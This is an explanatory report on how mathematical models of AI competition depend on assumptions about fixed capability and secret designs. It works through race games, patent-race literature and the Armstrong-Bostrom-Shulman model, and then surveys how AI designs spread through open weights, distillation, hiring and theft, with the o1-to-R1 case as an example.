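# Modelling AI competition when capabilities and designs spread quickly

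## What does a model of AI competition assume about capability and secrecy?

A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, are competing to build the most capable AI systems, and their governments increasingly treat the outcome as a matter of national power. Since at least 2013, philosophers, economists and political scientists have written mathematical models of this competition. Most of these models start from the worry that a developer afraid of losing will skip safety work it would otherwise do.

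Many models of AI competition make the simplifying assumptions that each developer's capability is fixed, or at least that nothing a rival does can raise it, and that each developer's designs stay with that developer. Neither assumption fits real AI development well, since followers often reproduce much of what leaders have done within months. Only some of the models' conclusions hold despite this mismatch.

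Capability is how well a developer's best AI system performs, treated as a number that can be compared across developers. The frontier is the highest capability any developer has reached. The leader is the developer at the frontier, and a follower is any developer behind it.

### A race between two companies

A strategic model, or game, specifies the players, the choices open to each, what each player knows when it chooses, and the payoff to each player for every combination of choices. The modeller then looks for an equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player could gain by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium is a prediction of what self-interested players will do, and it can be bad for all of them.

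*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a simple model of AI competition that the researchers Domingos and Han designed. Two companies race over an unknown number of rounds. In each round, a company either works carefully, which costs money and moves it forward one step, or works fast, which moves it forward one and a half steps but raises the chance of a setback. The company that is ahead at the end wins a prize, and the two split it if they tie.

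The payoffs in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) correspond to a prize of 100, market revenue of 36 over the whole race, which the companies share in proportion to their speed, and a bill of 9 for safety work. Take companies that stick to one choice throughout. Two careful ones each get half the prize and half the revenue, less the cost of care: 50 + 18 − 9 = 59. If one speeds while the other takes care, the fast one collects the whole prize and 60% of the revenue, 121.6 in all, and the careful one is left with 5.4. Two fast companies get 68 each. A setback wipes out the earnings of the company that suffers it, so the payoffs to speed have to be multiplied by the chance of avoiding one. With a 30% risk of a setback, one company's expected payoffs are:

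| | Rival takes care | Rival speeds |
|---|---|---|
| **Take care** | 59 | 5.4 |
| **Speed** | 85.1 | 47.6 |

Each company does better by speeding, whatever its rival does. Both therefore speed and expect 47.6 each, instead of the 59 they would get if both took care. This is a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) identifies it as a central tenet of the case for racing, but disputes that real AI competition has this structure.

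Competition doesn't always create this dilemma. In the same game, once the risk of a setback passes about 51.5%, mutual care becomes an equilibrium alongside mutual speed, and each company does best by matching what it expects the other to do. Above about 92.1%, mutual care is the only equilibrium. What the companies can see of each other doesn't affect these results, because each makes one choice for the whole race, but it matters a great deal in models where players watch and react.

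### Three ways to fix capability

"Capability is fixed" can describe three quite different modelling choices, and a criticism that lands on one may miss the others.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) assigns each team a random level of AI-building ability before the race begins, and that level does not change afterwards.

A second approach lets capability grow, but only through a developer's own effort. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms choose a development speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability at time *t* is its starting level plus the sum of its own past speeds:

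A(t) = A(0) + ∫₀ᵗ a(s) ds

The right-hand side of the equation includes nothing about the rival. If one firm races for four months while the other moves at half speed, it gains a lead of two units, and the lead stays at two units if both race from then on. The follower can see the leader's results but learns nothing from them that helps it build. In the two-company game above, too, a company's steps forward depend only on its own choices.

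A leader may also treat its rival's capability path as fixed, even when everyone accepts that capability changes. To decide whether to slow down, the leader needs a forecast of its rival, and the easy forecast extends the rival's recent progress in a straight line. That forecast ignores how the rival might respond if the leader changes course. Older research on industrial races already contains this contrast. Fudenberg and Koh distinguish models in which firms commit to an investment schedule from models in which they observe their rivals' progress and respond to it.

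In the LessWrong post *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) object to the frozen forecast. They divide the capability of Chinese models into a homegrown part, which rests on domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. If American companies slowed down, the derived part would have less to draw on. They want to know how large the gap would be after a slowdown, and today's lag doesn't settle that. A frozen forecast can also underestimate a rival that reacts to the leader's pause by putting more into its own research.

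### Designs that stay with their maker

Modellers seldom state the assumption that designs do not spread between developers. They make it implicitly, by leaving out any term for one developer acquiring another's discovery.

The two-company game shows how much this assumption can matter. If the risk of a setback stays at 30% but a careful company can copy all of a fast rival's progress at no cost, the two finish level and split the prize, though they still share revenue in proportion to speed. Speeding against a careful rival is then worth (50 + 21.6) × 0.7, or about 50.1, which is less than the 59 from mutual care. Taking care against a fast rival is worth 50 + 14.4 − 9 = 55.4, which is more than the 47.6 from speeding too. Care is now the better choice whatever the rival does, so the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

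This result is fragile. It requires copying to be complete, because if the careful company finished even a fraction of a step behind, the fast one would take the whole prize and the payoffs in the table would apply again. It would also fail if copying lowered the careful company's payoff by more than 7.8, because speeding would then be the better reply to a fast rival and mutual speed would again be an equilibrium. Still, changing one assumption about who can use a design was enough to reverse the prediction.

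Secrecy also needs to be divided into two kinds: secrecy of technique, where rivals do not know how a developer built a system, and secrecy of achievement, where they do not know how capable the system is or that it exists. A company that publishes record test scores but not its training methods has only secrecy of technique. A company that follows a published recipe with far more computing power, and keeps the resulting model secret, has only secrecy of achievement. The Manhattan Project had both kinds for most of its existence.

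OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, is an example of a public achievement that relied on a secret technique. It was the company's first "reasoning" model, one that does extra computation before it answers. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) note in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that OpenAI disclosed little about its methods, but that the release showed the approach could work at scale. Competitors redirected their efforts toward a goal they now knew was reachable, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model of its own. Secrecy about techniques and secrecy about achievements are therefore distinct but related, because rivals can learn from a public achievement where to look for the technique.

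In a model, secrecy of technique determines how fast a follower can learn from the leader, while secrecy of achievement determines what players know when they choose. One version of Fudenberg and Koh's race includes only secrecy of achievement. In that version, a firm's internal capability stays hidden until the firm deploys its AI model after a fixed delay, which gives it time to build a lead before its rival can react. After deployment, the rival learns only how far behind it is.

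### Three things called imitation

"Imitation" and "diffusion" cause similar trouble, because writers on AI competition use them for at least three processes.

Copying technology means reproducing a rival developer's methods or results, for example by reverse-engineering its model. This raises the copier's capability. Below, "diffusion" means the spread of a capability or design between developers by any route.

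A developer copies a rival's conduct when it adopts the rival's way of behaving because that behaviour brings an advantage. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) models a population of developers, some of which always follow safety precautions and some of which never do, to see which behaviour prevails. A developer that switches to skipping precautions gets faster without learning anything about anyone else's designs. Responsible conduct can spread too. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describes a "Race to the Top" in which responsible practices at one company push others to match them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice won them over, and that those companies then take more interest in it. He also describes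 rivals adopting published safety methods, which is copying of technology. Conduct and technology can spread together, but a model needs a separate mechanism for each.

A model can be widely adopted even if it is behind the frontier, so its number of users is poor evidence of what its developer could build. Wu (2026), in *Are the US' AI models better than China's?*, an opinion article in the *South China Morning Post*, argues that China is pursuing mass adoption with models that are cheap and good enough, rather than challenging American control of the frontier.

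### Gap, lag and catch-up time

People describe a lead in AI as a gap in test scores, as the number of months the follower is behind, or as the number of months the follower will take to catch up. These are different quantities, and *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) defines each separately.

Suppose the leader's best system scores 60 on an agreed index today and the follower's scores 48, and both have been gaining two points a month. The capability gap, G, is the leader's capability minus the follower's, here 12 points. The calendar lag is the time since the leader had the follower's present capability. The leader reached 48 six months ago, so the lag is six months.

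Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to match the leader if the leader stopped improving now. It can't be calculated from the scores alone, because it depends on where the follower's two points a month come from. The table compares a follower that relies entirely on its own research with one that currently gets four-fifths of its progress by copying the leader. In both cases, the leader stops improving at month 0.

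| Month | Leader | Follower, own research only | Follower, four-fifths copied at month 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 48 | 36 | 36 |
| 0 | 60 | 48 | 48 |
| 3 | 60 | 54 | 52.9 |
| 6 | 60 | 60 | 56.3 |
| 9 | 60 | 66 | 58.5 |
| 12 | 60 | 72 | 60.0 |

Until month 0, the two followers' scores are indistinguishable. After that, the self-reliant follower catches up in six months and then moves ahead, while the copier takes twelve months to catch up. In the last column, copying closes a constant share of the remaining gap each month, about 13%, which is the diffusion rate, δ. As the gap shrinks, there is less left to copy, so the follower relies more on its own research, which adds only 0.4 points a month.

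The proportions are close to those in Gan's main worked example, which has a six-month lag, a twelve-month catch-up time and 81% of the follower's initial progress coming from diffusion. Gan took the lag and the catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calculated the 81% from them, so none of these figures is a measurement.

### What depends on the assumptions

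A model's assumptions about capability and secrecy determine how long a lead lasts, how much winning is worth, and whether a leader has time to slow down. If capability grows only through a developer's own effort, a lead lasts until the follower outworks the leader, but if designs spread, the follower can narrow the gap while doing less research. Winning is worth a great deal if the winner alone keeps the technology, whereas Arbel and Tokson expect "only minimal rewards for temporarily gaining the lead" unless the leader uses it to disable the rival permanently. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that even an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks that reaching very low risk would take many years of slowdown, and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, judges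 the American lead over China to be far shorter than that. The news site The Decoder reported that Anthropic has sketched a future in which that lead reaches 12 to 24 months, but only if the United States closes loopholes in its chip controls and cracks down on distillation. The length of the lead depends on how much Chinese labs can copy, which a model with fixed capabilities and completely secret designs cannot represent.

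## What do the standard race models conclude, and which results need the assumptions?

Several recent models of AI competition build on older research about patent races, in which firms pay for research and the first to invent something takes most or all of the reward. Economists developed patent-race models from the late 1970s onward, partly to work out whether competition speeds up invention. Some of these models allowed rivals to copy a finished invention, but most left out copying during the race. That omission matters more for AI, because developers release a long series of improving systems and followers can learn from each one.

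### Patent races in which nobody pulls ahead

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, had each firm choose its research budget once, at the start. A larger budget buys a higher monthly chance of success, which stays constant until somebody wins. When another firm joins, each firm spends less because it is less likely to win, but under a technical condition total spending rises and the invention arrives sooner on average. Tom Lee and Louis Wilde (1980) changed one detail by having firms pay a running cost that ends when someone wins, so an extra rival reduces a firm's expected costs as well as its expected reward. In their model, each firm spends more when a rival joins.

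Reinganum (1982), in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, let firms vary their research speed over time. A firm that has accumulated knowledge *z* has succeeded with probability 1 − e^(−λz), where λ measures how easy the invention is. Until a firm succeeds, each new unit of knowledge is therefore equally likely to bring the breakthrough, however much the firm already has. A firm with ten years of research has no better chance next month than a newcomer working at the same speed. Loury's model and Lee and Wilde's share this feature, which is why Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, objected that such games aren't really races.

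In Loury's model and in Lee and Wilde's, firms have no way to learn from each other's research. Reinganum explicitly assumed that a firm's findings stay secret while the race lasts, which she called "private knowledge". Firms in her model may respond to how much knowledge a rival has accumulated, but they cannot use that knowledge. Once one firm succeeds, the others imitate the invention immediately and at no cost, and each receives a reward no larger than the innovator's.

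Raising the imitator's reward slows every firm's research. Firms still do some research when imitators earn as much as the innovator, because a firm that only waits risks nobody succeeding before the deadline. Imitation can also reverse the effect of adding a rival. With a perfect patent, an additional rival makes each firm work faster, but in Reinganum's case where all *n* firms share the market equally after the breakthrough, it makes each firm work more slowly. Each firm in that case earns 4/(n + 1)² of what a patent would have been worth, which is 44% with two firms and 25% with three.

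So even in 1982, the answer to whether competition speeds up invention depended on whether rivals could copy the result. In a separate 1981 paper, Reinganum had also examined the case where every firm can use research findings during the race.

### Races in which a lead accumulates

In Fudenberg and colleagues' simplest model, two firms work at the same fixed pace, and a firm's chance of making the discovery rises with the time it has already spent on research. One firm starts slightly earlier. A firm working alone would expect a profit, but if both kept going until the discovery, both would expect a loss.

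The firm that starts second drops out immediately, however short the other's head start. If both carried on, the leader would be the first to gain enough experience for continuing to pay even against an active rival. From then on the leader would never quit, and the follower, still expecting a loss, would have to. Because the follower can foresee this, it does better to leave at once.

This argument assumes that the follower can't overtake the leader. Fudenberg and colleagues relaxed that assumption in two ways. In one version, research has two stages, so a less experienced firm can get lucky in the first stage and jump ahead. In the other, firms observe their rivals with a delay, so a follower can catch up before the leader notices. In this second version, a firm can advance one step per period, or two steps at more than double the cost. Firms that are level near the finish both choose the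 faster pace. A follower one step behind randomises between quitting and choosing the faster pace, and a follower two or more steps behind quits. As the delay gets shorter, a smaller deficit is enough to make the follower quit.

Christopher Harris and John Vickers (1985, 1987) studied similar races in which firms watch each other's progress. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) groups these papers with the 1983 work as studies of how laggards become discouraged. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) reached a milder result. In its two-stage race, the leader does more research than the follower, and both increase their efforts if the follower catches up. The paper also considers licensing and research joint ventures, a form of diffusion in which firms share results only by agreement.

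In the 1983 models, a firm gains experience only from its own research. Watching a rival helps it decide whether to quit but doesn't help it make the discovery. If the follower could also copy one step per period for free, it could draw level from two steps behind in a single period by sprinting while the leader moved at the slower pace. The proof that a follower two steps behind should quit assumes it would still be at least one step behind after sprinting, so the proof would no longer hold. The follower might still quit for other reasons.

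### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

Armstrong and colleagues circulated the best-known model of AI competition in 2013 and published it in a journal in 2016. The model does not include time. Each of *n* teams receives a capability, *c*, at random, with every value between 0 and a maximum µ equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI.

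The winner's safety level, s, is also the probability that its AI works as intended. With probability 1 − s, the AI causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each other team, where *e* is enmity, the amount a team loses when a rival succeeds instead of it. A team does not care who wins if e = 0, and regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster if e = 1. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, write the expected payoffs as s for the winner and (1 − e)s for each loser.

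The maximum capability, µ, determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If µ is large, the gap in capability between teams is usually bigger than any team could make up by dropping its precautions. If µ is close to zero, the winner depends almost entirely on how much safety each team gives up, and in equilibrium the teams take almost no precautions.

Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities. The leader is ahead by G, the capability gap, and has chosen safety level s. To win, the follower must choose a safety level just below s − G. Winning would then be worth almost s − G to it, while losing is worth (1 − e)s. The follower gains by undercutting the leader if

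s − G > (1 − e)s

which simplifies to s > G/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without inviting this response, so it chooses

s = G/e, or 1 if G/e is greater than 1.

With G = 0.4 and e = 0.8, the leader chooses s = 0.5. To win, the follower would have to cut its safety to just under 0.1, which would give it a payoff of slightly less than 0.1. Losing would give it 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so it has no reason to undercut. If the leader had chosen 0.6, the follower could have won with a safety level just under 0.2, for a payoff of almost 0.2 instead of the 0.12 it would get from losing. The leader therefore wins with a 50% chance of causing a disaster, even though it started with a substantial advantage and both teams would suffer from a disaster.

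Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might reach such an outcome gradually, each reducing its precautions a little in response to the other. The formula is the same for more than two teams, with G as the gap between the best and second-best teams.

Reducing enmity makes the leader safer. Bova and colleagues studied one way to do this, a "windfall clause", in which developers promise in advance to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes. If the winner in the example gives away half the prize, and both teams value the donations as highly as their own profits, effective enmity falls from 0.8 to 0.4. G stays at 0.4 because the teams don't share knowledge. G/e is then 1, and the leader takes full precautions.

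### Why more information can be dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues compared three cases. In the first, no team knows any capability, even its own. In the second, each team knows only its own, and in the third, every team knows everyone's. Putting two teams and an enmity of 0.8 into their formulas gives these probabilities of disaster, averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have:

| What teams know | Skill matters less (µ = 1) | Skill matters more (µ = 2) |
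|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.5% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 63% | 27% |
| Everyone's capability | 59% | 35% |

In both columns, the race is safest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals', and Armstrong and colleagues found that this holds throughout their model. Without that information, a team chooses its precautions for an average situation, whereas a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a specific reason to take fewer precautions.

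Either of the other two cases can be the safer one. When everyone's capability is public, the winner takes risks if the second-best team is close. When capabilities are private, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too. This quickly becomes rare as µ rises, so private knowledge is safer than public knowledge in the second column. When µ and enmity are both low, public knowledge can be safer, as in the first column. An additional team always raises the danger when capabilities are public or completely unknown, but can reduce it when they are private and µ is high.

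These comparisons concern only the secrecy of achievements. Even when every capability is public, a team can't use what a stronger rival has learned to improve its own. Armstrong and colleagues mention "sharing technologies or discoveries", but as a way to build trust and so reduce enmity. In their equations, sharing would lower enmity (e) without changing any team's capability (c). Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) later studied how uncertainty about rivals' capabilities affects investment in safety.

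Information about a rival's system, such as that revealed by the release of OpenAI's o1, can show competitors both where they stand and what to build. The finding that information raises danger therefore applies when teams can compare capabilities but learn nothing useful from doing so. If the information also helps a follower catch up, it changes G, so the three cases no longer differ only in what teams know.

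### Copying after the race and during it

Some models of AI competition allow for diffusion after somebody has won. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by the research organisation RAND, consider two countries that each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. Exactly one of them builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can substitute for people on most or all economically and militarily relevant tasks. The first country receives A, and the other receives B, which includes the benefits of adopting the technology later. If either country accelerates, both bear a cost, c, that represents the added risk of catastrophe. Acceleration raises a country's chance of being first from one half to 1 − x if its rival keeps to the normal pace. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma if

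(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Suppose A = 100, B = 20, x = 0.3 and c = 10. The left-hand side is 16, so each country accelerates whatever the other does. If the technology spreads more fully after the race and B rises to 60, the left-hand side falls to 8. Mutual restraint is then an equilibrium, although mutual acceleration remains one. The dilemma therefore depends on the winner keeping most of the benefit. Abraham and colleagues also acknowledge that a lagging developer might profit from the leader's efforts, and that a large enough gain would change the game.

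*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares a race without copying to one in which copying is complete and immediate. Three companies each decide how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. The model covers the period from when AI automates machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company has its own frontier and keeps its findings private. Arriving earlier improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three.

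In Gan's main scenario, racing companies finish this period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would extend it to 69 months and reduce the chance to 6%. These figures are illustrative, not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from the AI Futures Project, and set how strongly the companies compete for the prize so that the model would reproduce the assumed racing speed.

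A company in this model accepts another month of delay only if it reduces cumulative risk by enough. Under a common rule, the required reduction is 0.25% a month, which is the cost of receiving profits later. For a racing company, it is about 8.3%. Of this, 0.25 points again come from receiving profits later, 0.5 from ignoring the risk the company imposes on the other two, and 7.5 from the chance to take the prize from a rival.

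Gan then supposes that every company publishes its capability findings immediately. All three now share one frontier, so none can gain a lead by speeding up. Each company's research also changes the arrival date and the risk for all three together, so a company can no longer gain time for itself while leaving most of the added risk to others. The required reduction falls back to 0.25%, and the companies slow to the pace of the common rule without agreeing to a rule. If Gan instead keeps the frontiers separate and only stops the prize from rewarding speed, the period lasts 55 months and the chance of catastrophe is 12%.

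Publication would have a weaker effect in practice than in the model. Gan notes that a delay before release gives the publisher a temporary lead, and that companies would keep some research private. The model also leaves out foreign competitors, who would see the published findings too. Still, the contrast shows that much of the original result depends on assuming that companies cannot copy each other.

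*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models firms deciding when to deploy AI whose safety is uncertain. A first-mover advantage can make them deploy too early, but they may also hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments, so that too few enter the market.

### The assumptions side by side

The table compares the main models of races between AI developers. It omits the population models of Han and colleagues, in which developers copy each other's behaviour. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), which the table includes, models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In this model, splitting an industry among more firms shifts resources toward speed and raises the risk of catastrophe.

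| Model | Does capability change? | Do rivals see it? | Can rivals copy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | No, chance sets it once | Only in the public case | No |
| Abraham and colleagues, single-round game | No level; the chosen pace sets the odds of being first | No, countries choose simultaneously | Only after someone builds AGI |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | No level; speed sets the odds of being first | No progress to watch, since firms choose once | No |
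| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Yes, through own effort | Yes, at once or after a delay | No |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | Yes, at a fixed pace until the firm stops | Yes, though news of a stop may arrive late | No |
| Gan, main model | Yes, through own research | Has no effect, since companies fix their plans at the start | No |
| Gan, full publication | Yes, through everyone's research | Yes | Yes, at once |

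Several conclusions depend on the "no" in the last column. The clearest is that a small lead can drive followers out, because copying could let a follower catch up when its own research could not. Another is the speed of Gan's race, because full publication removes the reason to hurry. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops keeps only the technology it has already built, so a rival that continues alone pulls further ahead every month. If the firm that stopped could copy its rival's progress, continuing alone would be less rewarding.

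The formula s = G/e is more robust, because the reasoning about undercutting depends only on the gap when the teams choose their precautions, whether chance, research or copying produced it. Without the assumption, however, it is no longer valid to draw G at random and then hold it fixed. Copying before the finish would reduce G and so lower the leader's safety, while copying after it would give losers a larger share of the benefits, which would lower e and raise the leader's safety.

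The effect of shared danger doesn't depend on the last column either. In Abraham and colleagues' inequality, a large enough c makes mutual restraint an equilibrium for any values of A and B, and diffusion only changes how large c must be.

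## By what routes do AI designs spread, and what stays secret?

A developer's AI design has several parts, which reach rivals at very different speeds. Some spread on the day of release, others only when an employee changes jobs. A race model with no term for copying treats the design as a single thing that only its developer has.

### The parts of an AI system

A language model passes text through a long series of calculations. The architecture is the layout of those calculations, and the weights are the billions of adjustable numbers in them. A developer sets the weights by training the model, first to predict text from a huge collection and then to perform particular skills. Much of the later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process adjusts its weights to make successful behaviour more likely.

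Training uses data, such as worked solutions by human experts, and training environments, which are practice tasks with an automatic check on the result. Engineering know-how is knowledge that people seldom write down, such as which experiments failed and how to keep thousands of chips working together for months. Compute is the chips and the power to run them.

| Part | What outsiders can see | How hard it is to copy |
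|---|---|---|
| Architecture | All of it if the developer releases the weights, otherwise little | Easy, since a short program describes it |
| Training method | Whatever outline the developer publishes | Months of experiments, fewer with a full recipe |
| Data and environments | Very little, even for most open-weight models | Expensive to rebuild, though distillation recovers some of their effect |
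| Weights | All or nothing | Trivial after a release or a theft |
| Engineering know-how | Little | Slow, because it travels with people |
| Compute | Roughly how much there is | A rival must buy, rent or smuggle its own |

Releases that developers describe as "open" usually cover only some of these rows. As Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Beyond the Binary* (2025), many leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders can run and modify the model but can't rebuild it from scratch. Once the weights have been released, nobody can take them back.

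A follower that copies the leader's weights closes the capability gap, G, immediately but only once, and the copy helps much less with the follower's next model. Copying the leader's training method does not narrow the gap at first, but it speeds up everything the follower builds later. A single diffusion rate, δ, does not distinguish between these effects.

### Six routes between developers

The most open route is publication. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (Axios, 2026) reports that developers in blind tests preferred it to every leading American model for building the visible part of websites. Releases like this also carry designs from China back to the United States. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each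 other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent American developers building products on Chinese open models.

Distillation requires only a model's answers, and some of it is legal. The American company Thinking Machines did the first stage of training for its Inkling model independently, but according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, it began the next stage with material generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit equivalent use of their models' outputs. Distillation of a new model can also start quickly. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic released a new model while the Chinese company MiniMax was distilling an older one, and MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

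When researchers change employers, they take know-how with them. A former Google DeepMind researcher and two former Meta researchers founded the French company Mistral AI in 2023. The two from Meta had worked on Llama, Meta's open-weight model, and Mistral released its first model within about five months. Higher pay also draws researchers and their knowledge toward the leading companies. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a group that studies trends in AI, notes that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power.

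Designs could spread through suppliers that serve several rivals. Companies such as Scale AI, Surge and Mercor pay experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning, then sell the results to AI developers. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale. Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave because customers feared Meta would learn from their orders what they were working on. Nobody has shown that a design reached Meta this way.

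At least one theft has reached the courts. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. Ding had taken thousands of pages about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while working with Chinese technology companies. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) recounts a break-in at OpenAI in July 2026, in which the security start-up Hacktron took over two employees' accounts. The break-in shows that OpenAI was vulnerable, but not that anything was stolen. Neither case involved a rival obtaining a model's weights.

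Finally, a developer can work out a design for itself once it knows that the result is possible. DeepMind showed in November 2020 that its AlphaFold 2 system could predict protein shapes with unprecedented accuracy, but did not publish the full method until July 2021. By then a small academic team had nearly reproduced the system from limited public information. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because other teams put in the effort once somebody has proved that it can succeed.

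### From o1 to R1

DeepSeek's response to OpenAI's o1 is the best-documented reproduction of a frontier method. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. In the accompanying post, it disclosed that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to train the model to reason at length before answering. It published graphs showing that accuracy rose with more of this training and with more time to think, along with a few complete examples of the model's reasoning. It withheld the algorithm, the practice problems, how it scored attempts and the model's size. Users saw only a summary of the reasoning, and OpenAI cited competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the rest.

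Rivals therefore knew the general direction and how large the gain was, but had to work out the rest, including whether training should reward each step of the reasoning or only the final answer. They also had to find out whether the model needed a procedure for searching through possible next steps, as game-playing programs do.

DeepSeek previewed a reasoning model on 20 November 2024, ten weeks after o1, and released R1 with its weights and a technical paper in January 2025. The paper describes failed attempts at scoring individual steps and at tree search. DeepSeek succeeded with a simpler method, which was to give its existing base model, V3, mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers and reward correct answers in the right format. It used a reinforcement learning algorithm that it had published in February 2024.

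This procedure alone produced the model R1-Zero. During training, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, but its reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages. To make R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on a few thousand readable examples, then alternated reinforcement learning with further training on selected answers. R1 scored 79.8% on the same test, slightly above the 79.2% that DeepSeek reported for the December version of o1. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations and speculates that o1 took ten times as many.

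OpenAI accused DeepSeek of stealing o1's hidden reasoning. DeepSeek later denied training R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train its base model contained some AI-written text. DeepSeek also trained R1-Zero without any worked examples of reasoning. This doesn't establish what data R1 was trained on, but it shows that reinforcement learning could supply most of the new ability without copied reasoning.

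DeepSeek already had a strong base model, a suitable algorithm and experienced staff. Together these made up its absorptive capacity, the skill and equipment a developer needs before it can use what others have discovered. A company without these would have learned the same facts from OpenAI's post but could have done little with them.

### Shared architectures

Once a developer releases weights, others can adopt its architecture almost immediately. Sebastian Raschka's *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, first published in 2025 and extended since, compares published designs. Much of their resemblance comes from two components. A "mixture of experts" divides parts of the network into many small sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each piece of text, which saves computation. The attention mechanism lets the model relate each word to earlier ones. DeepSeek's version, multi-head latent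 attention, compresses the data the model must store to do this, while the older grouped-query attention reduces storage by sharing data between calculations.

| Open-weight model | Released | Experts per layer | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | December 2024 | 256 | Latent |
| Llama 4 Maverick (US) | April 2025 | 128 | Grouped-query |
| Qwen3-235B (China) | April 2025 | 128 | Grouped-query |
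| Kimi K2 (China) | July 2025 | 384 | Latent |
| gpt-oss-120b (US) | August 2025 | 128 | Grouped-query |
| Mistral Large 3 (France) | December 2025 | 128 | Latent |
| GLM-5 (China) | February 2026 | 256 | Latent, with DeepSeek's later sparse attention |

Kimi K2 is essentially DeepSeek-V3 with more experts and half as many attention heads, the units that relate tokens to one another. Mistral Large 3 has half as many experts as DeepSeek-V3, each twice the size. Both companies adopted a rival's architecture within a year of its release and changed a few dimensions.

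Models with nearly the same architecture still perform differently, so data, training and compute must account for much of a developer's advantage. This comparison covers only models whose developers published their weights. Closed developers may have better architectures, but followers have come close to the frontier without them.

### How much Chinese capability comes from the United States?

In their December 2026 post, tilmanr and Schaeffer count chips, espionage and distillation in the American-derived part of Chinese capability, along with training environments that Chinese developers buy, researchers who return from the United States, and the help that Chinese staff get from using American models in their work. They single out distillation because it plausibly has a large effect and is relatively fixable.

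These components would respond differently if the leader stopped. The gains from distillation and espionage would dwindle to nothing as G shrinks, but smuggled chips would keep working whatever American companies did. A model should therefore group those chips with the follower's own research, even though they came from abroad. This means the American-derived share is larger than the share that would fade during a pause.

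Most of the evidence on distillation comes from companies that say their models were targeted. Anthropic, which does not sell access to Claude in China, reported in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had exchanged over 16 million prompts and answers with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report by the Washington think tank SCSP, cites a second Anthropic disclosure, which attributes 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June 2026, or about 640,000 a day, to operators linked to Alibaba. SCSP cautions that nobody has independently verified these counts, and that a narrowing gap in test scores does not show how much of the progress came from Chinese engineering and how much from distillation.

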